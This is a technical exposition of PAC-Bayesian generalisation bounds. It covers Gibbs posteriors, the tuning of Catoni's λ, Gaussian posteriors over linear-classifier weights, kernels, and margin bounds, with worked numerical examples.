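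Alquier compares two grids for λ. The grid 1, 2, …, m adds ln m to the ln(1/δ) term of the bound, while a geometric grid of the powers of e up to m adds only about ln ln m. For m = 1000, these additions are 6.9 and 1.9. However, the nearest power of e may be too small by a factor of almost e, which inflates the penalty by the same factor. Catoni uses the powers α^k of any α > 1, without an upper limit, and gives α^k a share 1/((k+1)(k+2)) of δ, so that the shares add up to 1. With α = 2, the bound in the example is 0.189, at λ = 512.

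Catoni also gives a formula for the approximate position of the best λ:

λ ≈ √( 2m(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (R_S(Q)(1 − R_S(Q))) ).

In the example, this value is 715, which gives a bound of 0.1765, compared with 0.1762 at the true optimum. If the divergence and the training risk stay roughly constant as the sample grows, the best λ grows like √m, so the best C = λ/m shrinks towards zero.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) avoids a grid of parameter values by dividing the possible outcomes into cells, finding the best parameter for each cell and applying the union bound over the cells. The resulting bounds have no parameter for the learner to choose.

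### Why the best posterior is a Gibbs posterior

For fixed C, m and δ, Catoni's bound increases with C R_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/m and depends on Q in no other way. The best posterior is therefore the one that minimises

C·m·R_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = λR_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P).

The learner would put all of Q's weight on the classifiers with the fewest training errors if it minimized only the training risk, and it would leave Q equal to P if it minimized only the KL term.

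The identity from the proof of the general theorem gives the minimiser directly. Set φ(h) = −λR_S(h), write Z for E_P[e^(−λR_S(h))], and let Q_λ be the prior reweighted by e^φ:

Q_λ(h) = P(h) e^(−λR_S(h)) / Z.

This is the Gibbs posterior. The identity then reads

λR_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = −ln Z + KL(Q‖Q_λ).

Z does not depend on Q, and KL(Q‖Q_λ) is zero if Q = Q_λ and positive otherwise. So Q_λ is the only minimiser, and the minimum is −ln Z. The proof works for continuous priors as well as for finite lists.

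For countable classes, Germain and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to prove that the Gibbs posterior minimizes the objective. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one classifier to another must leave the objective unchanged to first order, since otherwise the move or its reverse would lower it. This requires λR_S(h) + ln(Q(h)/P(h)) to have the same value for every h, which is true only of the Gibbs posterior. The ratio of posterior to prior weight is therefore proportional to e^(−λR_S(h)), so it is lower for classifiers with higher training risk.

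Substituting the minimum into Catoni's bound gives a guarantee that depends on the data only through Z:

R(Q_λ) ≤ (1 − (δZ)^(1/m)) / (1 − e^−C).

*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) uses the logarithm of Z as a computable substitute for the sum of training risk and divergence.

### An example with four classifiers

Suppose there are four classifiers and 100 training examples. The table gives each classifier's prior probability, number of training errors and Gibbs posterior probability at two values of λ.

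| Classifier | Prior | Training errors | Posterior, λ = 10 | Posterior, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.1 | 5 | 0.205 | 0.834 |
| h₂ | 0.4 | 8 | 0.609 | 0.166 |
| h₃ | 0.4 | 20 | 0.183 | 0.000001 |
| h₄ | 0.1 | 50 | 0.002 | less than 10^−19 |

Each additional training error multiplies a classifier's weight by e^−C. At λ = 10, C is 0.1 and the factor is 0.905, so h₁'s advantage of three errors does not make up for a prior four times smaller than that of h₂. At λ = 100, the factor is 0.368. Three errors then change the ratio of the weights by a factor of 20, so h₁ has five times the weight of h₂. The two weights are equal at λ = 46.

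At λ = 10 the posterior has a training risk of 0.097 and a divergence of 0.25, and with δ = 0.05 Catoni's bound is 0.434. At λ = 100 the training risk falls to 0.055 and the divergence rises to 1.62, but the bound falls to 0.152. If the learner compares both values of λ and keeps the better one, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ) and the bound rises to 0.162.

A still larger λ makes the bound worse. At λ = 1000, the posterior puts practically all its weight on h₁, and the bound is 0.425. Most of this increase comes from using C = 10 in the formula, which is far too large for a training risk of 0.05, and not from the change in the posterior. Catoni's bound with C = 1 holds for every posterior, and for the one concentrated on h₁ it gives 0.155.

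*PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies the same procedure to a finite list of controllers for a physical system, with an average cost in place of the error rate. The paper computes the Gibbs posterior for each λ on a grid Λ and keeps the λ with the smallest bound, which includes the term ln(|Λ|/δ).

Alquier points out that the choice of λ matters more for a Gibbs posterior than for the classifier with the lowest training risk. For that classifier, λ affects only the guarantee, but for a Gibbs posterior it also affects the predictions. If the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it may therefore give poor predictions as well as a poor guarantee.

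### Temperature and free energy

The names come from statistical mechanics, which describes a system of many particles by a probability distribution over its possible states. At temperature T, a state with energy E has probability proportional to e^(−E/T), in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. In the Gibbs posterior, each classifier corresponds to a state, its training risk to the energy, and 1/λ to the temperature. Physicists call the distribution a Gibbs measure, and Germain and colleagues call it a Boltzmann distribution.

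Dividing the objective by λ gives

R_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ,

which corresponds to the free energy, the average energy minus temperature times entropy. The negative of KL(Q‖P) takes the place of entropy, since it is largest when Q is as spread out as the prior. A physical system in equilibrium at a fixed temperature minimises its free energy, and the Gibbs posterior does the same. The minimum is −(ln Z)/λ.

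As λ goes to 0, which corresponds to a very high temperature, the Gibbs posterior approaches the prior and its divergence from the prior goes to 0. As λ increases, the posterior's training risk falls and its divergence rises, unless all the classifiers have equal training risk, in which case neither changes.

As λ goes to infinity, the posterior becomes the prior restricted to the classifiers with the lowest training risk and rescaled. Because the number of training errors is a whole number, a region of weight vectors shares the lowest value that has positive prior probability. The posterior therefore does not usually collapse onto a single weight vector, even under a continuous prior. The divergence goes to ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of that region.

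If this lowest number of errors is zero, Catoni's bound has a useful limit as λ grows. In the first section's example of classifiers on a circle, suppose the directions with no training errors form an arc of prior probability 0.01. With 1000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1 − exp(−(ln 100 + ln 20)/1000), which is less than 0.8 per cent. If every classifier makes some training errors, the bound goes to 1.

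### When it is also a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian statistician needs a model of how the labels arise. Suppose the model is that some classifier h gives the correct label for every input, but noise flips each label independently with a known probability η < 1/2. If h disagrees with k of the m labels, the probability of these labels given the inputs is

η^k (1 − η)^(m−k),

which is proportional to exp(−k ln((1 − η)/η)). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior and rescales. The result is the Gibbs posterior with

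C = ln((1 − η)/η), or λ = m ln((1 − η)/η).

So the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior for this model at one particular temperature. For η = 0.1, C is 2.2, more than three times the value that minimised the bound in the running example.

The difference has consequences when the model is wrong. If C stays at 2.2 and the training risk stays at 0.1, Catoni's bound goes to 0.22 as the sample grows, and no amount of data lowers it further. The actual risk can also remain too high. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, studied a learner that minimises

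m H(R_S(Q)) + κ KL(Q‖P),

where H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability R_S(Q), and κ sets the weight of the divergence. The solution is again a Gibbs posterior. With q for its own training risk, its inverse temperature is (m/κ) ln((1 − q)/q). For κ = 1 this is the Bayesian posterior of the noise model with η estimated from the data, a procedure that statisticians call empirical Bayes.

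Zhu and colleagues calculated the learner's exact worst-case true risk in the limit of infinite data when the labels come from an arbitrary distribution. For κ = 1, suppose that some posterior with a true risk of 0.1 has a divergence of at most 10 from the prior. With enough data, the learner should get close to 0.1, but for some priors and data distributions its true risk converges to a value as close as we like to 0.278. The noise model assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, whereas in these cases the errors of the good classifiers depend on the input.

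The remedy is to let κ grow with the sample. If κ grows well above a constant rate but well below m/ln m, the excess risk vanishes in the limit, and it vanishes fastest when κ grows at a rate of about √m. If κ grows faster than m, the learner gives too little weight to the data and stays near the prior. With κ of order √m, λ is also of order √m instead of m, as in Catoni's formula for the best λ. This agrees with his monograph's result that the expected risk of the Gibbs posterior approaches the lowest risk in the class if λ goes to infinity while λ/m goes to zero.

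### The same posterior for the square-root bound

Other bounds, including the kl bound and the square-root bound, also lead to Gibbs posteriors. A posterior Q with the same divergence from the prior as Q_λ can't have a lower training risk than Q_λ, because Q_λ minimises λR_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P). Any bound that increases with both the training risk and the divergence is therefore smallest at some Gibbs posterior, or at the limit of Gibbs posteriors as λ goes to infinity. The best λ depends on the bound.

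McAllester had proved this for his square-root bound in 2003, for finite classes. His inverse temperature β satisfies

β = 2√( (2m − 1)(KL(Q_β‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2) ).

The right-hand side is the reciprocal of the rate at which the square-root term grows with the divergence. Near its minimum, the bound therefore changes in the same way as the free energy R_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β. Since the bound holds simultaneously for all posteriors, the learner can adjust β to the data without a union bound. Online learning algorithms such as weighted majority also assign Gibbs weights to a set of predictors, updating them after every example, but McAllester notes that their guarantees require the right β in advance.

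The equation is hard to solve directly because β appears on both sides. In the example with four classifiers, we can start from any β, compute the posterior and its divergence, insert the divergence into the right-hand side to get a new β, and repeat. The values converge to β = 94, where the square-root bound is 0.292.

McAllester warned that the equation can have several solutions, and that the bound can have several local minima. Suppose there are 1000 examples, δ = 0.05, and only two classifiers. One has almost all of the prior probability and a training risk of 0.30. The other has a prior probability of 2^−72 and a training risk of 0.18. At β = 309 practically all the weight is on the more probable classifier, the divergence is close to zero, and the equation holds. It also holds at β = 703, where practically all the weight is on the other classifier and the divergence is about 50. The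 bound is 0.377 at the first solution and 0.356 at the second. A learner that starts from the prior and repeats the update stops at 309 and misses the better posterior. (There is a third solution between them, where the bound has a local maximum.)

McAllester also found a simpler posterior that avoids the equation for β. It is the prior restricted to classifiers whose training risk lies in a window of width 1/m, then rescaled. Under mild conditions on the prior, the bound for this posterior exceeds the optimum by at most 1/m, plus the effect of one more ln m under the square root. His proof requires a loss that varies continuously with the classifier's parameters, which excludes the 0–1 loss.

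## Gaussian distributions over weight vectors

The Gibbs posterior minimises Catoni's bound, but for linear classifiers its training risk and divergence are integrals over all weight vectors, usually with no closed form. Germain and colleagues point out that random sampling can approximate these integrals, but the precision is uncertain because nobody knows how long the sampler has to run. They therefore consider only Gaussian posteriors, as Langford had done, because both quantities then have exact formulas. Catoni's bound is at least as large for the best posterior in this family as for the Gibbs posterior, but a learner can compute it exactly for any member of the family.

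The prior is P = N(w_p, I) and the posterior is Q = N(w, I). A weight vector v drawn from Q has independent, normally distributed entries with variance 1, and their means are the entries of w. The learner fixes the prior's centre w_p before seeing the data, then uses the data to choose w. Without prior information about which direction is likely to work, the learner sets w_p = 0.

One reason to choose a Gaussian prior centred at 0 is that, apart from the choice of variance, it is the only prior that treats all directions alike and makes the weights independent, as *PAC-Bayes & Margins* shows. Independence means that the logarithm of the density is a sum with one term per weight. Because the prior treats all directions alike, this logarithm also depends only on ‖v‖², the sum of the squared weights. Only a linear function of ‖v‖² satisfies both conditions, and its exponential is a Gaussian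 density.

### The divergence

Write a draw from Q as v = w + z, where the entries of z are independent standard normal variables. The two densities have the same constant in front, so it cancels in their ratio:

ln( Q(v)/P(v) ) = ( ‖v − w_p‖² − ‖v − w‖² )/2 = ‖w − w_p‖²/2 + z·(w − w_p).

The last term has mean zero, so averaging over z gives

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w_p‖²/2.

The divergence is therefore half the squared distance between the two centres. When w_p = 0, it is ‖w‖²/2, the same term a soft-margin SVM adds to its hinge loss.

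### The Gibbs risk

Let G(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a. It falls from 1 to 0 as a increases, and G(−a) = 1 − G(a). For example, G(0) = 0.5, G(1) = 0.159 and G(2) = 0.023.

Take one example (x, y) and a random weight vector v = w + z. The classifier h_v gets the example wrong if y(v·x) is negative. Dividing by ‖x‖ does not change the sign, and it gives

y(v·x)/‖x‖ = y(w·x)/‖x‖ + y(z·x)/‖x‖.

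The first term on the right is the constant ‖w‖γ, where γ = y(w·x)/(‖w‖‖x‖) is the normalised margin. The second is the projection of z onto a unit vector. Since z has the same distribution in every direction, this projection is a standard normal variable. The classifier errs when the projection is below −‖w‖γ, so it errs with probability G(‖w‖γ).

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) writes this proof as an integral over all the weights, with the axes rotated so that the first one points along yx. Only the first coordinate of v then affects the prediction, and the integral over each of the other coordinates is 1.

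Averaging over examples gives the two risks of the Gibbs classifier:

R_S(Q) = the average of G(‖w‖γ) over the training examples,

R(Q) = the average of G(‖w‖γ) over new examples from D.

The kl bound now becomes a statement about w. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector w satisfies

kl(R_S(Q), R(Q)) ≤ ( ‖w − w_p‖²/2 + ln(ξ(m)/δ) ) / m.

We can compute everything here except R(Q) from the training data. Catoni's bound uses the same formulas for the training risk and the divergence.

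The training risk of h_w counts each example as 0 or 1, whereas the Gibbs risk changes gradually with the margin. An example on the hyperplane contributes one half, and an example just on the wrong side contributes slightly more. The Gibbs classifier can therefore have a lower training risk than h_w. Suppose ‖w‖ = 10 and h_w misclassifies 10 per cent of the examples, each with a normalised margin of −0.01, and classifies the rest correctly with a margin of 0.5. The misclassified examples contribute 0.54 each and the others almost nothing, so the Gibbs classifier's training risk is about 0.054, compared with 0.1 for h_w.

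### The majority vote is the linear classifier

Under a Gaussian posterior, classifiers that predict the correct label have a fraction 1 − G(‖w‖γ) of the posterior weight. This fraction is more than half exactly when γ is positive, which is when h_w is correct. The majority vote therefore makes the same predictions as h_w.

A more general argument assumes only that Q is symmetric about w, meaning that it has the same density at w + z and w − z for every z. Take an input x with w·x > 0. The products (w + z)·x and (w − z)·x sum to 2(w·x), which is positive, so at least one of them is positive. At least half the weight of each pair w ± z therefore goes to the label +1. If |z·x| < w·x, both products are positive and both vectors predict +1. As long as such pairs have positive probability, +1 receives more than half of the total weight. The same argument with the signs reversed covers inputs with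 w·x < 0.

Germain and colleagues state the result for every posterior Q that is symmetric about w, but ties are possible if Q puts no probability near w. For example, if Q puts probability 1/2 on each of w + z and w − z, and these two vectors classify x differently, the vote on x is tied. A Gaussian centred at w has positive density everywhere, so ties can occur only for inputs on the hyperplane defined by w.

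The result connects the random classifier to the deterministic one used in practice. A learner can train an SVM, centre a Gaussian Q on its weight vector, and bound R(Q). The SVM's true risk is at most 2R(Q), because the SVM predicts the same label as the Q-weighted majority vote, and whenever that vote is wrong, classifiers with at least half of Q's weight are wrong.

### The length of the weight vector

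Multiplying w by a positive number does not change the predictions of h_w, but it changes both terms of the bound. The size of the random part z does not depend on w, so z affects the predictions less when w is long. As ‖w‖ grows, G(‖w‖γ) goes to 0 for examples with a positive margin and to 1 for those with a negative margin, so the Gibbs risk approaches the risk of h_w. But the divergence also grows, like ‖w‖².

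*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* illustrates the first effect with 200 random points in the plane, 100 for each label. It rotates a linear classifier h_w through all angles and computes the training risk of the Gibbs classifier for ‖w‖ = 1, 2 and 5. The risk of h_w is the same for all three lengths, and the Gibbs risk gets closer to it as ‖w‖ increases.

To see both effects, suppose that m = 1000, δ = 0.05, w_p = 0 and every training example has a normalised margin of 0.2. Then h_w makes no training errors, and the kl bound on the Gibbs classifier's true risk is as follows.

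| ‖w‖ | Training risk R_S(Q) | KL(Q‖P) | Bound on R(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.159 | 12.5 | 0.238 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 50 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.008 | 72 | 0.103 |
| 15 | 0.001 | 112.5 | 0.119 |

The best length is about 12. Increasing the length from 5 to 10 lowers the training risk by 0.136, which far outweighs the increase in the divergence. Increasing it from 12 to 15 raises the divergence by 40.5 and can lower the training risk by only 0.007.

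As with any other choice of posterior, the learner can look for the best length after seeing the data, so the length that the training algorithm produced doesn't matter. Langford recommends a numerical search between 1 and 100. The bound can have several local minima as the length varies, but he found only one for SVMs on reasonable datasets. Germain and colleagues use the same kind of search to compute bounds for SVMs and for AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote.

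Some papers leave the learned weight vector unchanged and vary the noise instead. Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues, in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, use N(w, σ²I) as the posterior. With N(0, σ²I) as the prior, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). They point out that changing σ is equivalent to rescaling w with the variance fixed at 1, so halving σ has the same effect on the bound as doubling ‖w‖.

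If every margin is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the bound at ‖w‖ = 12 rises from 0.103 to 0.278 because the training risk is now 0.115. Increasing ‖w‖ to its best value, about 17.5, lowers the bound only to 0.247, with a training risk of 0.040 and a divergence of 153.

More data can make up for the smaller margin. Doubling ‖w‖ to 24 restores the training risk of 0.008 but quadruples the divergence to 288. With 4000 examples, the bound is 0.098. In general, if the margins are halved, the learner needs about four times as many examples for a similar guarantee.

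The prior's centre can also make a large difference. In the case with margins of 0.2 and ‖w‖ = 12, moving the centre from the origin to a point 8 units away in the direction of w reduces the divergence from 72 to 8 and the bound from 0.103 to 0.034. Moving it the same distance in a perpendicular direction instead raises the divergence to 104 and the bound to 0.133. Germain and colleagues suggest setting aside some training examples to find a good centre.

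### Why the number of features does not appear

Neither the divergence formula nor the risk formula contains the number of features. The prior and the posterior have the same variance in every direction, so they differ only along the line between their centres, and the other directions add nothing to the divergence. A prediction depends only on the projection of v onto x, and the noise in that projection has variance 1 regardless of the number of weights.

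The divergence of 72 in the example corresponds to about 104 bits, compared with 3,200 bits in the countable bound for 100 rounded weights. The divergence would be the same for a million weights.

With many features, a typical draw from Q is very different from w. With 10,000 features and ‖w‖ = 12, a typical draw v has length about 101 and makes an angle of about 83 degrees with w. Yet a random v correctly classifies an example with a normalised margin of 0.2 with probability 0.992. The noise is long because it has 10,000 components, but these are in perpendicular directions, so very little of the noise lies along any particular x.

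The features still affect the bound through the margins. If irrelevant features double the length of every x and w gives them zero weight, w·x stays the same but the normalised margins halve. In the example, this raises the best bound from 0.103 to 0.247. Having many features does not in itself loosen the bound, but the learner has to find a direction in which the margins are large compared with the lengths of the feature vectors.

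### Kernels

An SVM with a kernel is a linear classifier on transformed inputs φ(x), which may have far more features than x. The algorithm never computes φ(x). It uses a kernel function k(x, x′) that gives the product φ(x)·φ(x′) directly, and it writes the weight vector as a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σ α_j φ(x_j). The bound needs only three quantities, all of which we can compute from the kernel:

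w·φ(x) = Σ_j α_j k(x_j, x),

‖φ(x)‖² = k(x, x),

‖w‖² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j).

Computing the margins takes most of the time, but Langford notes that it is usually faster than training the SVM. His version does not cover SVMs that add a constant b to w·φ(x) before taking the sign. One can include b by adding a feature that always equals 1, with weight b, but this changes the vector lengths and the normalised margins.

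Some popular kernels correspond to infinitely many features, which makes the meaning of N(0, I) less obvious. A vector with infinitely many independent entries of variance 1 has infinite length, so it lies outside the Hilbert space that contains w and the vectors φ(x). Rivasplata and colleagues distinguish two meanings. The first is a Gaussian distribution on the Hilbert space itself, but its variances must have a finite sum, so its covariance cannot be I. The second is a distribution on the larger space of all infinite sequences, with independent entries of variance 1.

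The formulas still hold with the second meaning. Although v has infinite length, φ(x) has finite length, and the infinite sum v·φ(x) converges with probability 1 to a normal variable with mean w·φ(x) and variance ‖φ(x)‖². The divergence is still ‖w‖²/2. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* describes the same construction in terms of Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions of x rather than weight vectors.

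### Other covariances

The posterior doesn't have to have the same covariance as the prior. For a prior N(w_p, Σ_p) and a posterior N(w, Σ) over N weights, Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues (2012), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors*, use the general formula

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ ln(det Σ_p / det Σ) + tr(Σ_p⁻¹Σ) + (w − w_p)ᵀ Σ_p⁻¹ (w − w_p) − N ].

The probability of error on an example becomes G( y(w·x)/√(xᵀΣx) ), where xᵀΣx is the variance of v·x. With these formulas, the bound can again depend on the number of features.

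Suppose the prior is N(0, I) and the posterior is N(w, sI), and the learner may choose s. The Gibbs risk depends only on the ratio r = ‖w‖/√s. If we hold r fixed and minimise the divergence over s, the best choice is s = N/(N + r²), which gives

KL(Q‖P) = (N/2) ln(1 + r²/N).

This is always less than r²/2, the divergence when both variances are 1, and approaches r²/2 as N grows. In the example with margins of 0.2 and r = 12, the difference is as follows.

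| Features | Smallest KL(Q‖P) | Bound on R(Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 44.6 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 71.5 | 0.102 |
| No limit | 72 | 0.103 |

Adjusting a single variance, rather than keeping it at 1, makes the bound much smaller when there are only a few features but barely reduces it when the number of features is much larger than r².

The prior can also have different variances in different directions. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues use a separate part of the data to find a promising direction and give the prior a larger variance τ² along it. If the prior is centred at 0 with τ = 10, a weight vector w of length 12 in that direction has a divergence of 2.5 instead of 72. If w is perpendicular to that direction, the divergence rises only to 73.8. Stretching the prior is safer than moving its centre, which increased the divergence to 104 in the earlier example when the direction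 was wrong.

Crammer, Mohri and Pereira (2009), in *Gaussian Margin Machines*, went further and learned the posterior's whole covariance matrix together with its mean. Their algorithm looks for the Gaussian closest to N(0, aI), as measured by the divergence, that classifies every training example correctly with probability at least η, a number between 0.5 and 1. By the formula for the error probability, this means that every training example must satisfy

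y(w·x) ≥ c √(xᵀΣx),

where c is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability η. An SVM requires the same margin for every example. Here the required margin depends on how uncertain the posterior is in the direction of x. If no Gaussian satisfies all the conditions, the algorithm allows violations and adds a penalty for them, as a soft-margin SVM does.

The problem is convex after a change of variables and can be kernelized. The inverse of the optimal covariance matrix is a multiple of I plus a weighted sum of the matrices xxᵀ for the training examples. The posterior therefore has less variance along the examples that influence the solution, and the most variance in directions orthogonal to all of them.

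Crammer and colleagues justify the method with a simplified PAC-Bayesian bound, which is approximately 1.7 times the training risk plus 2.7 times the usual divergence term. When all the conditions can be satisfied together, the training risk is at most 1 − η, so minimising the divergence for a fixed η minimises the bound. This justification is weaker when some examples violate the conditions. Following the bound closely would then make the problem non-convex, so the researchers used a simpler penalty in their experiments.

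In those experiments, the algorithm learned to tell apart each of the 45 pairs of handwritten digits in a standard dataset. It trained on 100 examples per pair, in ten random repetitions, with images reduced to 64 pixels. Its average test error was lower than an SVM's on 36 pairs, and its error varied less between repetitions on 28.

The best results came from h_w, the deterministic linear classifier at the centre of the posterior, with η = 0.54. The learned covariance therefore improved this classifier. However, the bound is of no use at that setting, because a training risk of up to 0.46, multiplied by 1.7, already gives up to 0.78 before adding the divergence term. The Gibbs classifier did best with η close to 1 and was wrong almost half the time when η was close to 0.5.

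## Margin bounds for a single linear classifier

The Gaussian bounds of the previous section use the margin of every training example and limit the risk of the Gibbs classifier. A margin bound limits the true risk of h_w itself and uses only the fraction of training examples with margins below a threshold γ. In this section w has length 1 and feature vectors have length at most 1, so the margin of an example is y(w·x). If feature vectors have lengths up to B, the same bounds hold with γ/B in place of γ. An example with a margin below γ is a margin error, even if h_w classifies it correctly, and R_γ(w) is the fraction of training examples that are margin errors.

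A large margin leads to a guarantee because, when every training example lies at least γ from the hyperplane, w can change slightly without changing any of the predicted labels. A posterior can then spread over many weight vectors, and so stay closer to the prior, without raising the training risk. The proof requires spreading the posterior widely enough even when there are many features, and then turning the guarantee for random weight vectors into one for w.

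### The volume of consistent weight vectors

In *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers* (2000), Herbrich and Graepel used volume to measure how much a weight vector can vary without misclassifying any training example. They assumed that some linear classifier labels every example correctly, and they used a prior that is uniform over the unit sphere of weight vectors. Suppose that h_w makes no training errors and that its smallest normalised margin is γ. For each training example x, the predicted label changes at the hyperplane of weight vectors v with v·x = 0. The angle between w and this hyperplane is at least arcsin γ, so every v within that angle of w classifies the whole training set correctly. These vectors form a cap on the sphere, centred at w.

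If the posterior is uniform over the cap, its divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the cap's prior probability. McAllester's 1998 theorem then bounds the risk of the Gibbs classifier. By the symmetry argument of the previous section, the risk of h_w is at most twice the Gibbs risk. With a simple upper limit on the divergence, the result is

R(h_w) ≤ (2/m) [ d ln( 1/(1 − √(1 − γ²)) ) + 2 ln m + ln(1/δ) + 2 ],

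where d is the number of features or the number of examples, whichever is smaller.

For small γ, the logarithm that multiplies d is about 2 ln(1/γ) + ln 2. The best earlier margin bound grew like 1/γ², so Herbrich and Graepel described theirs as an exponential improvement. They concluded from their bound that feature vectors should be scaled to equal length before training, because an SVM maximises the normalised margin only if all feature vectors have the same length. In tests with polynomial kernels on two small datasets, one medical and one sonar, with 100 random splits of each, scaling lowered the SVM's test error in almost every setting.

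The drawback is the factor d. With 1000 examples, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, the bound is 0.116 for 10 features and 0.82 for 100, and it is vacuous for 124 or more. For a kernel with infinitely many features, d equals m, and the bound can fall below 1 only if γ exceeds about 0.92. Herbrich and Graepel acknowledged the dependence on dimension. In *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor's main objection was that the result does not scale well to high-dimensional feature spaces.

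For 100 features and γ = 0.2, calculating the volume exactly reduces the divergence from the simplified formula's 390 to about 163. The exact divergence still grows by about ln(1/γ), or 1.6, with each additional feature, because the cap is narrow in every direction. *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes* (Biggs and Guedj, 2021) showed that if no random weight vector may change a margin by more than a fixed amount, then for any prior there is some w for which the divergence is at least proportional to the number of features. To avoid this dependence, the proof has to let random weight vectors misclassify a few of the examples.

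### A Gaussian cut off at μ

Langford and Shawe-Taylor start from the prior P = N(0, I) over weight vectors v. The posterior Q is this prior restricted to the half-space v∥ ≥ μ, where v∥ is the component of v along w and μ is a cut-off, and rescaled to have total probability 1. Q has the same distribution as P in every direction perpendicular to w.

The prior probability of this half-space is G(μ), where G is the Gaussian tail probability from the previous section. As with the cap, the divergence depends only on this probability:

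KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/G(μ)),

whatever the number of features. For μ = 3, G(μ) is 0.00135 and the divergence is 6.6. For large μ, G(μ) is approximately e^(−μ²/2)/(μ√(2π)), so the divergence is approximately μ²/2 + ln(μ√(2π)).

The next step is to find how much this randomness adds to the training risk. Split x into its component x∥ = w·x along w and a perpendicular part of length x⊥. Then

v·x = v∥x∥ + z x⊥,

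where z is a standard normal variable. Take an example with margin at least γ, so that y x∥ ≥ γ. Since v∥ ≥ μ, the first term pushes the score towards the correct label by at least μγ. The classifier h_v errs only if the noise z x⊥ outweighs this. The noise has standard deviation at most 1, so an error has probability at most G(μγ).

To keep this probability at or below a chosen ε, set μ = G⁻¹(ε)/γ, where G⁻¹(ε) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. If every margin error counts as a certain mistake, the training risk of the Gibbs classifier is at most R_γ(w) + ε. The kl bound then gives the first theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all w, γ and ε,

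kl( R_γ(w) + ε, R(Q) ) ≤ [ ln( 1/G(G⁻¹(ε)/γ) ) + ln((m + 1)/δ) ] / m.

This inequality applies when R(Q) exceeds R_γ(w) + ε; otherwise R_γ(w) + ε is already an upper limit.

For a rough formula, Langford and Shawe-Taylor take G⁻¹(ε) = 3 and ignore ε, which is then only 0.00135. If there are no margin errors, the theorem becomes approximately

R(Q) ≤ [ 9/(2γ²) + ln(3√(2π)/γ) + ln((m + 1)/δ) ] / m.

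For γ = 0.25, the first two terms are 72 and 3.4. The researchers report that the bound is below 1 around m = 100 and below 0.5 around m = 200. At δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.83 and 0.42 for these sample sizes. For large m, the bound is close to 9/(2γ²m).

They also give a version that uses each example's margin instead of a single threshold. It bounds the training risk of Q by the average of G(μ y x∥/x⊥) over the training examples. Each term is a valid bound when h_w classifies the example correctly. But when h_w misclassifies it, any v∥ above μ makes an error more likely than the formula allows, so a learner should count each misclassified example as a full error.

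The cut-off posterior gives almost the same bound as the shifted Gaussian of the previous section. In the earlier case of 1000 examples with all margins equal to 0.2, the cut-off posterior with μ = 12 has a divergence of 75.4 instead of 72 but a slightly lower training risk, and both bounds are 0.103. A later lecture, *Simple Sample Complexity for Machine Learning* (Langford, 2007), used the shifted Gaussian instead.

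### A bound for the fixed classifier without doubling

The simplest way to get a guarantee for h_w is to double the Gibbs bound. This works well if there are few margin errors, but it also doubles the margin error term R_γ(w). With 20 per cent margin errors, the doubled bound stays above 0.4 no matter how much data there is.

The second theorem of Langford and Shawe-Taylor avoids this by using part of the margin to absorb the noise. It compares margin errors at two thresholds, γ for w and γ/2 for the random weight vectors. Divide the random score by μ to put it on the same scale as w·x:

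v·x/μ = (v∥/μ) x∥ + z x⊥/μ.

The first term has the same sign as w·x and is at least as large in absolute value. The second term is noise with standard deviation at most 1/μ. If μ = 2G⁻¹(ε)/γ, the probability that the noise exceeds γ/2 in a given direction is at most ε.

We count h_v as wrong on an example whenever y(v·x)/μ is below γ/2. If a training example has margin at least γ under w, this quantity falls below γ/2 only if the noise moves it by more than γ/2, which happens with probability at most ε. The training risk of Q under this stricter definition of error is therefore at most R_γ(w) + ε. The loss is still 0 or 1, so the kl bound applies and limits the risk of Q on new examples under the same definition.

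The last step goes back from v to w. If h_w misclassifies a new example, the margin under w is zero or negative. The random score then reaches γ/2 on the correct side with probability at most ε, so nearly every draw of v also counts as wrong on that example. The true risk of h_w is therefore at most ε more than the risk of Q for the stricter notion of error. The result is

kl( R_γ(w) + ε, R(h_w) − ε ) ≤ [ ln( 1/G(2G⁻¹(ε)/γ) ) + 2 ln((m + 1)/δ) ] / m.

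The bound has a second logarithm because the definition of an error now depends on γ, which the learner may want to choose after seeing the data. David McAllester pointed out to the researchers that the proof had to account for this choice, and they did so with a union bound over a grid of γ values spaced 1/m apart. Biggs and Guedj later avoided the grid by fixing the size of the noise and the error threshold in advance, then lengthening the posterior's mean vector as γ decreases.

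The second theorem uses a μ twice as large as the first theorem's, so the divergence is about four times as large. With no margin errors and large m, its bound on R(h_w) is therefore about 18/(γ²m), compared with 9/(γ²m) from doubling the first theorem's bound. With 10,000 examples, γ = 0.25, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.00135, doubling gives 0.026 and the second theorem gives 0.038. If 20 per cent of the examples are margin errors, doubling gives 0.515, which is above the error rate of random guessing, while the second theorem gives 0.315.

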